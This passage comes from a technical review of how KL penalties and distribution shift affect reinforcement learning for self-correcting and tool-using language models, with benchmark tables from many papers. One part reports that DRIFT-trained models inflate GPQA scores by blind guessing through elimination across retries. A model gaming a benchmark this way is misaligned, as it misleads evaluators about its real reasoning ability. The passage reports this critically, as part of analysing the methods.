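| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% | 62.2% → 65.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% |
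| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% | 36.3% → 38.3% |
| Bao and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.9% → 53.4% | 52.3% → 53.6% | 53.2% → 57.4% |
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 71.9% → 74.4% | 72.1% → 74.8% | 71.3% → 76.6% |

SCoRe's final accuracy is within half a point of plain training in every row. It does best against plain training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it finishes 0.5 points ahead. Its correction gain there is 2.6 points, against 1.1 for plain training, but about a point of that difference comes from a weaker first attempt. The lead in final accuracy comes almost entirely from one of the four problem sets, MinervaMath, where SCoRe scores 37.7% and plain training 35.4%. SCoRe also scores slightly higher than PAG on that set.

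These comparisons provide limited evidence about the first-attempt penalty, because it is unclear whether Jiang and colleagues' version of SCoRe included it. They state that they used no KL regularisation in reinforcement learning and gave every method the same training settings, with a KL coefficient of zero. Yet they describe SCoRe's first stage as constraining first answers to match the base model. If their version did not include the penalty, its near-tie with plain training is evidence only about the two stages and the bonus.

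Jiang and colleagues' plain training may also be a stronger baseline than the one Kumar and colleagues saw collapse, which rewarded only the second answer. Jiang and colleagues describe a multi-turn set-up that rewards each answer separately, so training improves the first answer directly.

All the SCoRe results in the table come from researchers who were proposing a rival method and had less reason to tune SCoRe. The size of SCOP's lead over SCoRe is also unclear, because Bao and colleagues report different SCOP figures for what appears to be the same test. The figures above come from their analysis of revision, but their main results give SCOP 60.4% on DeepSeek-Math and 78.6% on Qwen. SCoRe's figures match in both sets.

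Their experiments support using some KL penalty in this setting. SCOP applies one weight to the whole output. On DeepSeek-Math, accuracy was 57.5% at a weight of 0.001, 60.4% at 0.05 and 53.4% at 0.5. On Qwen, it was 74.6%, 78.6% and 72.9% at the same weights. PAG worked with no penalty, so the best weight may depend on the algorithm and on how far training moves the model from its starting point.

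Jiang and colleagues also tracked how often the second answer differed from the first as they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. This rate fell sharply with plain training and less with SCoRe, and PAG kept it higher than either. It also fell quickly in a version of PAG that always revised, even when it had judged the first answer correct. PAG's rate is not strictly comparable with the others, because the model writes a second answer only when it has marked the first as wrong, and a change is more likely in those cases.

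By this measure, plain training had largely collapsed. The model it produced still gained 1.9 points of accuracy between attempts, almost the same as SCoRe's 2.0, whereas the untrained model lost 0.8. Some of the changes that disappeared during training must therefore have been harmful. The curves show how often a model changes its answer, which on its own is a poor guide to whether revision helps.

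### Later mistakes are harder to criticise

Bao and colleagues also measured the distribution shift that arises when training proceeds in rounds. They trained three successive models on critiques of recorded solutions, then had each model criticise the solutions of all three. The table shows critique accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, by majority vote over eight critiques.

| Critic from | Solutions from round 1 | Solutions from round 2 | Solutions from round 3 |
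|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25.1% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Round 2 | 31.5% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | 30.6% | 32.5% | 24.8% |

The second and third models did better on the previous round's solutions than on their own. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between the critic and the solutions it is now given, since each round trains on solutions from the round before.

The columns suggest a further cause. The third round's solutions were evidently harder to judge, since every critic did worst on them, including the first two models, which had no part in producing them. The third model was still the best of the three at judging them. DeepSeek-Math shows the same pattern, with 18.5%, 19.2% and 20.1% in the last column. So between rounds 2 and 3 the critics improved, but their accuracy on their own solutions fell because the solutions had changed.

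Bao and colleagues tested the effect of stale solutions during reinforcement learning by freezing the solutions in one run and letting the current model write them in another. Test accuracy rose and then declined with frozen solutions, but kept improving until it levelled off with fresh ones. The model in the frozen run also could not improve its solutions through practice, so not all of the difference is due to distribution shift.

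### Examples of revision before reinforcement learning

SCoRe relies on Stage I to produce revisions worth reinforcing, whereas other methods start by training on examples. *S²R* (2025) first applies supervised fine-tuning to constructed transcripts in which a model tries a solution, checks it and corrects it. It then strengthens this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding either the final result or individual steps.

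Self-rewarding correction, which Wei Xiong and others introduced in 2025, also trains a model to judge its own answers and starts with extensive supervised fine-tuning. According to Jiang and colleagues, it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on MATH500 from 25.0% to 29.4% between attempts. This 4.4-point gain is the largest in their comparison for this model, but the final accuracy is the lowest of the trained models, below the 32.4% from single-answer training. Jiang and colleagues took the figures from the original paper and did not rerun the method, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

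Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, show more clearly what happens when the starting skill is weak, using mathematics problems in Korean. Before training, Llama3.1-8B corrected 68% of students' wrong solutions in English but only 35% in Korean. The researchers then trained three models with GRPO and gave each one wrong solutions to Korean problems it had previously failed, 100 from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. The trained models corrected between 2% and 29% of these.

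In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning, adjusting about 100 early-layer neurons that matter most for processing Korean. The training texts were worked corrections, written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that began in English and switched to Korean. After GRPO, correction rates rose to between 53% and 71% in five of the six cases.

| Model | GSM8K: GRPO alone | GSM8K: tuned first | MATH: GRPO alone | MATH: tuned first |
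|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues say the exception, Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, occurred because the model can solve most of those problems without correcting anything. But the test contained only problems the model had failed, so this explanation works only if the trained model solved them from scratch, without visibly correcting the earlier solution.

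They conclude that the tuning connected Korean input to reasoning skills the models already had in English. The texts also contained many examples of revision, which could have taught the models to revise directly. These examples are probably not the full explanation, because fine-tuning Llama on the same texts in other ways led to fewer corrections after GRPO. The experiments used no first-attempt penalty, so they do not repeat SCoRe. They also tested the models on recorded mistakes, which may be easier to correct than those a trained model still makes. *ScRPO* (2025) has the same limitation, since it measures self-correction on a stored pool of earlier wrong solutions. Its rewards on that pool rose during training for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

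### DRIFT reweights recorded transcripts

Writing new transcripts for every update makes on-policy training expensive. Mu and colleagues designed DRIFT to avoid this. The base model writes 16 transcripts for each problem, with up to five tries in each, and fine-tuning then gives more weight to the better ones. The weights come from the exponential formula for the best policy, applied to whole transcripts:

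$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{j} e^{R(\tau_j)/\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

The return R is 1 for success on the first try and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further try. Repeated answers incur a separate deduction. Without repeats, a first-try success has 2.7 times the weight of a second-try success and about 31 times the weight of a fifth-try success.

The denominator makes the weights for each problem average 1. If all 16 transcripts fail, the published algorithm still keeps them, so the model trains on wrong answers to that problem. Mu and colleagues found that sampling fewer transcripts made groups with uniform outcomes more common and brought results closer to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

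DRIFT trains only on the last answer in each transcript, so it doesn't teach the model to imitate the earlier failed attempts. But those attempts remain in its input, and they come from the base model. As training changes the model's own first answers, the original mismatch can return. Mu and colleagues tested a partial remedy on Qwen2.5-3B by recording new transcripts from the partly trained model halfway through training. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 58.2% to 59.6%, a gain of seven problems. The mismatch was apparently small in this run, perhaps because training lasted only 200 updates.

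They also compared DRIFT with a version of SCoRe trained on two tries, and with UFO, an on-policy method trained on five. The table gives the share of MATH500 problems that each model solved within five tries. The models got feedback after each wrong answer, so these figures are not comparable with those for unaided revision.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.2% | 38.2% |
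| Fine-tuning on unweighted transcripts | 53.6% | 44.0% |
| SCoRe, two tries | 55.8% | 45.0% |
| UFO, five tries | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| DRIFT, five tries | 58.2% | 48.2% |

DRIFT scored 2.4 and 3.2 points higher than SCoRe, but SCoRe had been trained with only two attempts and was tested with five. Training on the same transcripts with and without weighting gives a cleaner comparison, in which weighting added 4.6 points on Qwen and 4.2 on Llama. As the number of attempts grew, DRIFT's training time stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, while UFO became much slower.

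Mu and colleagues also report large improvements on multiple-choice tests, but these are weak evidence of better reasoning. Each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has four options. With five tries and a message after each wrong one, a program that guessed without repeating itself would score 100%. DRIFT reached 72.7% on Qwen, up from 47.9%, and its penalty for repeated answers encourages this kind of elimination. Mu and colleagues found examples of blind guessing, and note that UFO benefits from it too.

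The deduction's effect on mathematics was less obvious. Without it, DRIFT's accuracy on MATH500 fell by 2.6 points on the first try and by 2.4 points after five tries. Almost all of the deduction's benefit therefore appeared in the first answer, when the model had no earlier answer to repeat.

Recorded transcripts can also prepare a model for on-policy training. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 200 updates, using DRIFT for the first half and UFO for the second. The model solved 61.4% of MATH500 problems within five tries, compared with 57.4% when ordinary fine-tuning replaced DRIFT and 56.4% with UFO for all 200 updates.

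## From 2025: drift over many turns with tools

When a model revises its own answer, everything it reads after the problem is either its own text or a fixed instruction. A model with tools also reads text that no language model wrote, such as the output of a short program it has written or the results of a search query, and continues from there. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent.

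Tool output can help a model revise, because an error message or an impossible number shows that something is wrong. But it also adds a second source of distribution shift. Training changes the programs and queries the model writes, so the tool output changes too, and some of it looks unlike anything in the model's own text. Errors can also compound, because each turn builds on the earlier ones.

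The KL penalty does not act on the tools' replies, since they add nothing to the divergence of a transcript. Even a policy identical to the base model may therefore receive replies that it handles badly. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning. The model solved 51.9% of MATH500 problems in plain text but only 18.0% when it could run Python code, though some of that gap may come from failing to follow the required format.

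### How unfamiliar tool output destabilises training

Xue and colleagues trained this model on mathematics problems with GRPO, allowing five rounds of code at first and ten later. They gave it no examples of tool use beforehand and, as is standard, excluded the tool's text from the updates so that the model did not learn to imitate it. Training ran smoothly when the model could write only one response, but with several turns the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, repeatedly spiked in size and accuracy collapsed.

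One transcript shows how the collapse developed. In the first turn, the model assigned high probabilities to its own tokens but very low probabilities to some tokens in the program's output. With that output in its input, the model began to write stretches of improbable tokens in the second and third turns. Those tokens also became input, and the fourth turn was nonsense.

Another of their transcripts shows how odd a tool's reply can look. While working on a problem about circles in a triangle, the model passed a rounded decimal to a function meant for exact fractions. The program returned 4822752356869193/2251799813685248 instead of 272/127. The model wrote that the calculation was overly complex, and its next turn contained neither code nor an answer. Its sentences soon stopped making sense. Its geometry was wrong before it ran the program, so this transcript alone does not show that the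 reply caused the breakdown.

To explain the spikes, Xue and colleagues derive the size of the gradient that one token contributes, measured at the scores the network gives to possible next tokens. It is the product of three factors, divided by the number of tokens the model wrote:

- the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote it;
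- the distance between the transcript's reward and the average for the same problem, which GRPO rescales;
- a measure of surprise, √(1 − 2P(c) + ΣP(j)²), where P(c) is the probability of the chosen token and the sum covers all possible tokens.

The surprise factor is about 0.01 if the model chose a token to which it gave a 99% probability, and about 1.41 if it chose a token with a probability of 0.1% when another had 99%. The factor never exceeds √2, so it can keep gradients large but can't make them explode.

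The probability ratio has no such limit. If a token's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100, although the probability has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. GRPO ignores a token from a successful transcript once its ratio has risen too far, but it sets no upper limit on the ratio for tokens from failed transcripts. Training on a failed transcript lowers the probabilities of its own tokens, so a ratio of 100 for one of them must have another cause, such as an update on other text that changes the same weights.

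*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a further cause. Systems often shorten or summarise a long history before the model writes its next turn, while training recomputes the probabilities with the full history. The ratio therefore compares probabilities for two different inputs, and it can be far from 1 before any update. The paper also describes training in which short transcripts update the policy while an older version is still writing the long ones. If a thousand tokens have each become 1% more probable, each token's ratio is well within the usual limits, but the whole transcript has become about 21,000 times more probable. In this case the policy has drifted from an earlier version of itself, not from the base model.

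### Discarding transcripts with an empty turn

When improbable tokens make the last turn of a transcript break down, the whole transcript counts as a failure, so training also makes its good early turns less probable. According to Xue and colleagues, this pushes the policy towards finishing in a single turn. The outcome resembles behaviour collapse in self-correction, where the model also stops using its later turns.

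Their remedy, SimpleTIR, excludes from the update any transcript with a void turn, which is a turn that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and on AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems, averaged over 32 answers per problem. For the versions without the full filter, which trained unstably, it gives their best score within 1,000 updates.

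| Multi-turn training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn, but train on the transcript | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Ignore transcripts with a void turn (SimpleTIR) | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Xue and colleagues report a text-only baseline of 22.1% on AIME 2024, so multi-turn training without the filter, at 20.8%, did slightly worse than using no tools. The filter alone accounts for the rise from 20.8% to 50.5%, while the rise from 22.1% also includes the benefit of tools.

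The middle rows are some evidence against the gradient explanation. Ignoring improbable tokens, or tokens with high ratios, directly targets the supposed cause of the spikes, but it recovered little of the lost accuracy. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune and that these filters leave the reward problem unsolved. The fourth row supports their point about rewards, because that version also penalises the early turns of a transcript that later breaks down. Much of SimpleTIR's benefit may therefore come from not penalising those turns.

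Like many recipes for single-answer reasoning, the objective has no KL penalty towards the base model. Xue and colleagues do not test whether one would have prevented the collapse, but there is reason to doubt it, because the penalty depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a token, not on how improbable the token is. If an odd reply leaves both models equally uncertain, the trained policy can write improbable tokens with almost no penalty.

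### Collapse into markers without content

SimpleTIR's training did not use the KL divergence. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) included a small KL penalty and tracked the divergence in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained two small open models on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model handles a user's requests by calling software functions, with up to 30 turns per transcript. A transcript earned a reward of 1 only if both the outcome and the sequence of calls passed a check.

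When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained directly with reinforcement learning, the reward suddenly dropped and the KL divergence rose in sustained spikes. The model began to misplace the special tokens that mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends. At first, these tokens appeared in the middle of ordinary sentences. Eventually, the model opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn.

The model could still use tools, and the collapse was largely confined to the tool-call format used in training. Hao and colleagues tested it on another benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. In the training format, it scored 0%, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%.

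The penalty weight was 0.0001. In the standard objective, 100 nats of drift would then lower a transcript's score by only 0.01, so the run shows that a very weak penalty did not prevent collapse. Hao and colleagues did not compare different weights, but looked for a remedy in supervised training instead. The table gives final accuracy on BFCL-V3, averaged over four kinds of task.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
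|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.75% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 17.25% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with fine-tuning on failed tasks | 20% | 23.25% |

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning kept the reward and KL curves of Qwen2.5-1.5B smooth, but the reinforcement learning added only half a point. Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed after improving at first. Hao and colleagues blame a format mismatch, since the prompt included an empty placeholder for the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning but the fine-tuning examples had none. Alternating the two kinds of training worked for both models, perhaps because it repeatedly restored the correct format.

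The smooth curves also did not reveal a loss of accuracy elsewhere. On ACEBench, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.5% in the familiar format and 0% in the other after fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, far below the untrained model. If the reference for the KL curve is the fine-tuned model, as is usual in such pipelines, the curve does not measure any of the changes from fine-tuning.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the choice of examples matters. They used TextWorld, a text adventure in which the model explores rooms and handles objects by typing commands. After fine-tuning on 60 solved games, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 85% success with 400 games of reinforcement learning. Without examples, it reached 88% after 5,000 games. Fine-tuning on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, instead made the policy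 collapse quickly in TextWorld.

### A larger penalty weight in a text game

Wang and Ammanabrolu also varied the penalty weight. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO on TextWorld games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, then tested it on 100 new games. The table compares runs with the same learning rates and no discounting of later rewards. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words during training.

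| Penalty weight | Success at temperature 0.7 | Success at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78% | 71% |
| 0.005 | 66% | not listed |
| 0.001 | 43% | 57% |

The best run, at 90%, also had a weight of 0.01, with learning rates twice as high. The heaviest of the three weights gave the best results here, although a penalty that holds the policy back might be expected to slow learning. The 12-point difference between 0.01 and 0.005 could be partly due to chance, since each score comes from only 100 games. The 35-point difference between 0.01 and 0.001 is too large to explain this way, but training runs at the same weight may also vary.

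The sweep is weaker evidence about where training ends up, because it stopped after 30 passes through the training games, while the main experiments ran for 150. On games of the same size, the main experiments reached 55% with a limit of six steps, 80% with 12 and 88% with 16. The appendix gives their default weight as 0.001. If they used it, the small weight mostly slowed learning rather than preventing it. The best weight may also be higher than 0.01. The published ranking contains no larger value, but it omits configurations that did much worse, so a larger weight may have failed or may never have been tried.

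A KL weight chosen for one task may not suit a longer one. The divergence of a whole transcript is the sum of the expected divergences of its turns, by the chain rule. If a model drifts by one nat per turn, a weight of 0.01 therefore subtracts 0.02 from the score of a two-turn transcript and 0.3 from that of a 30-turn transcript. Averaging the penalty over tokens avoids this growth, but the weight then multiplies the average divergence per token instead of the total.

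### Collapses that a uniform penalty misses

A KL penalty can also keep a model close to the base model without preserving the behaviour that matters. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied a failure they call template collapse, in which the model still writes varied reasoning before each action, but the reasoning no longer depends on the situation. In a puzzle game, for example, it might make similar general remarks about planning wherever the pieces are.

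Training teams often watch entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. With X for the input and Z for the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning Z varies for the same input X. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. Template collapse lowers the mutual information while H(Z | X) stays high.

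KL divergence can miss the change, as an invented example shows. Suppose two inputs are equally common. For each, the base model writes general remarks half the time and a plan specific to that input half the time, with ten equally likely wordings of each. One trained policy writes only general remarks, and another writes only specific plans.

| Policy | KL from base model (nats) | Variety for one input (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
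|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| General remarks only | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Specific plans only | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

The penalty and the entropy are the same for both trained policies, although one ignores the input and the other always responds to it. Only a higher reward can therefore favour the second policy.

Wang and colleagues argue that in practice the reward often provides too little guidance. GRPO scores transcripts relative to one another, so the reward has no effect on the update when all the transcripts from the same starting situation earn the same reward. More generally, the size of the reward's gradient for a starting situation is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. Across starting situations, the researchers found that the reward's gradient grew with the variation in rewards, while the combined gradient of the KL penalty and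 an entropy bonus stayed about the same. The combined gradient therefore dominated where the rewards hardly differed.

This measurement does not separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the entropy bonus, which directly encourages variety whether or not it is useful. The penalty pulls the policy towards a base model that responds to its input, so a strong penalty should preserve some of that response. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* derives that closeness to the base model in KL implies closeness in mutual information. The penalty seems to restrain useful and harmful changes alike, rather than cause templates.

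Wang and colleagues tested different KL weights, entropy bonuses and strengths of a filter that keeps only the situations with the most varied rewards. They estimated the mutual information between inputs and reasoning by checking whether the model could match each piece of reasoning to its own input among the others in the batch. Changing the KL weight or the entropy bonus affected entropy more than it affected this estimate, and rarely improved performance clearly. Stronger filtering raised both the estimate and the success rate.

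With PPO on Qwen2.5-3B, the filter raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. With GRPO, it lowered success in FrozenLake by three percentage points. Across runs, the best mutual-information measure had a 0.39 correlation with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That makes it a more useful warning than entropy, but still a weak predictor of performance.

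### KL measured turn by turn

The collapse that Hao and colleagues observed suggests that rising KL divergence can be a useful warning sign. Two other papers measured divergence at each turn, but from reference models other than the base model.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied drift without training any models. They had open models hold conversations and compared their next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 after the same history. In one setting, a model played a customer with a fixed goal in an airline or retail conversation. The divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated within a limited range instead of growing with every turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated long-run divergence was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

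They obtained these levels by fitting a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. A downward slope implies that high values tend to fall back, but random measurement error also produces one, since an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. Their rewriting test lasted only eight turns, so it can't rule out slower growth over longer conversations. The weights never changed, so the results describe how a fixed model responds to a growing history and don't imply that drift from the base model stays bounded during reinforcement learning.

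In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied training with a larger teacher model as the reference. In on-policy distillation, a student model acts in an environment, and training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher on the student's own histories. At each turn, they compared the average divergence between transcripts that eventually failed and those that succeeded. If a high divergence signalled a mistake, the failed transcripts should have had the higher values.

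In ALFWorld, the opposite was usually true, and the difference grew in later turns. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to repetition. A failing student often gets stuck in a loop, such as repeating the same invalid action. Once the loop is in the input, the teacher also predicts that it will continue, so the two models make similar next-token predictions even though they would have chosen different actions at the start.

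They express this as a bound. Suppose the history forces a share λ of the next-token probability in the same way for both models, and the models disagree only about the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{measured}} \le (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{free}},$$

where KL_free is their divergence on the unforced part. If that part differs by 0.5 nats, the measured divergence can be as high as 0.4 nats when λ is 0.2, but at most 0.05 when λ is 0.9. The bound shows that repetition can hide disagreement. It does not establish that repetition caused the pattern in ALFWorld. The averages for late turns include only transcripts that last that long, so the successful ones among them are the slow successes, which may be unusual in other ways.

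In a search task that required several queries, by contrast, failed transcripts had higher divergence than successful ones, but the difference shrank in later turns. So in both tasks, divergence in late turns was a poor indicator of whether the student was failing.

The bound applies to any two models, so a loop could also hide how far the trained model has drifted from the base model, although Zhou and colleagues did not measure that. The collapse into empty tool calls was easier to detect, presumably because the base model would rarely have written them. A KL alarm is therefore likely to work best for failures that are improbable under the base model, and to miss those that the base model would readily continue.

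Averaging over a whole transcript makes late failures even harder to see. In ALFWorld, the deepest third of turns contributed only 3.6% to 4.5% of the total divergence from the teacher, so doubling the divergence in all those turns would raise the total by less than 5%.

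## The dispute over the penalty, 2025 to 2026: remove it, keep it or move the reference

The KL penalty originally guarded against errors in a learned reward model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that using a rule to verify answers removes this concern. They set the penalty weight to zero, which also saves the memory and computation needed to run the base model during training.

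*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty for a different reason. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point, so a penalty on distance restricts it unnecessarily. With DAPO, Qwen2.5-32B reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. Other recipes followed DAPO in removing the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs.

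These papers explain why they dropped the penalty but do not test the effect of removing it. DAPO's published breakdown attributes all 20 points to five other changes, with the largest gain coming from discarding problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Liu and colleagues use a weight of zero throughout. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares penalty weights from 0 to 1 directly, training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems. In the settings where training was stable, smaller weights gave higher accuracy.

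Several large training runs have also dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a training recipe for terminal agents, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its weight to zero. Removing the penalty does not always cause runaway drift. In one unpenalised run that Lambert shows, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing.

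Lambert argues that the main danger for such agents is now drift from the slightly older policy that generated the training samples. Newer methods limit that drift directly, for example by excluding tokens from the update if their probabilities have changed too much since sampling. In TMax, instability was absent below five model turns and grew beyond ten, so this danger may be minor with two attempts.

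### Forgetting, and where the penalty still helps

Training on a new task can damage older skills, and staying near the base model seems an obvious way to protect them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them much more.

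The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments, and 96% in a small image-recognition task, where Shenfeld and colleagues could train to completion. For the small task, they also calculated which set of correct labels lay nearest to the base model's predictions. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the important factor there was closeness to the base model, not the training algorithm.

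This is evidence for small drift, but not for a penalty, because none of their reinforcement learning runs had one and the models still stayed close to their starting points. On-policy training makes some of the model's existing answers more probable, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right/wrong rewards and under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy that diverges least from its starting point among those that always answer correctly.

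In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty by training Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, once with a penalty weight of 0.05 and once with zero. The balance between skills gained and lost was similar with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Divergence from the base model did not always predict forgetting in these experiments. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the limited forgetting under GRPO to on-policy data. Fine-tuning on answers that the model had written at the start of each pass through the data also caused little or no forgetting.

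Forgetting is therefore a weak argument for an explicit penalty when training is on-policy. The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward is a learned model, because the concern that Liu and colleagues set aside then applies. A penalty can also help keep the language coherent when a checker scores only the final answer and so does not reward intelligible reasoning.

Stale training data is another reason to keep the penalty. Large systems often update the model several times between generating an answer and training on it. Shah and colleagues simulated this with a long delay and a penalty weight of only 0.005. The penalty stabilised training that was otherwise unstable, provided they implemented it in one of two suitable ways.

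### Four weights, starting from the best checkpoint

A reliable checker does not guarantee that what a model learns will generalise. *ARMOR*, published in July 2026, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked after about 140 updates and then fell, while reward on the training problems kept rising.

The researchers resumed training from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty, using that checkpoint as the reference. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but accuracy also stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.

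That last result is weaker evidence against ordinary penalties than it seems. The model had already trained for 140 updates without a penalty, so adding one towards the base model pulled it back towards a much weaker policy. A penalty applied from the first update would not cause such a sudden pull. The test also covers only what happens after the peak, and its validation set has only 30 problems, although the researchers averaged scores over 32 answers to each.

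*ARMOR* attributes the failure to the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the reference solves a problem by ten equally common methods, and training concentrates on one of them. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, gives little weight to the methods that the policy has stopped using. Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs, so it grows without limit as the policy abandons the other nine.

| Share of the favoured method | Share of each other method | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
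|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 91% | 1% | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 99.1% | 0.1% | 2.23 | 3.92 |
| 99.91% | 0.01% | 2.29 | 5.99 |

In this example, reverse KL is at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Abandoning nine of the ten methods therefore lowers the score by at most 0.23 at a penalty weight of 0.1, and by at most 0.0023 at a weight of 0.001. If the favoured method is a shortcut that works on the training problems, the gain in reward can easily exceed the penalty.

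The researchers measured both divergences after 100 further updates. Larger weights sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. This result fits their account that the policy was dropping solution methods that the reference still used. The result does not show that losing those methods caused the fall in accuracy, because a policy that changes for other reasons can also have a high forward KL.

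### Adding correct answers from the reference

*ARMOR* replaces the penalty with examples from the reference. For each problem, the current policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm adds one correct answer from the reference. If the reference finds no correct answer, the algorithm leaves the problem out of the batch. The policy thus keeps getting credit for solutions it might otherwise abandon, but it trains only on problems that the reference can sometimes solve.

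The method also changes how far one update can move a token's probability. Like GRPO, DAPO stops reinforcing a token once the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time passes a limit. *ARMOR* mixes both probabilities with the reference's before taking the ratio. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase, the mixture is 80% policy and 20% reference, and a token had a 1% probability at sampling time. The usual limit is reached when the token's probability rises to 1.2%. If the reference gives that token a 40% probability, *ARMOR* raises this ceiling to 3.2%, so the policy can return more quickly to tokens the reference often produces.

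| Model and original training | Average on three mathematics tests, best checkpoint | After further training with *ARMOR* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% |

With QAE, another training algorithm, the model lost between one and two points on general knowledge and science tests. The researchers chose every checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, one of the three tests in the average, so the gains there may be inflated. On AIME 2025, the two models trained with DAPO improved by 2.9 and 6.4 points.

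In the 7B model, using only the reference answers stopped the decline, but accuracy levelled off below the full method's. Using only the mixed ratio raised peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37% to above 40%, but accuracy then collapsed. These results support using examples to preserve good solutions, but *ARMOR* does not compare this approach with an explicit forward-KL penalty.

### Moving the reference

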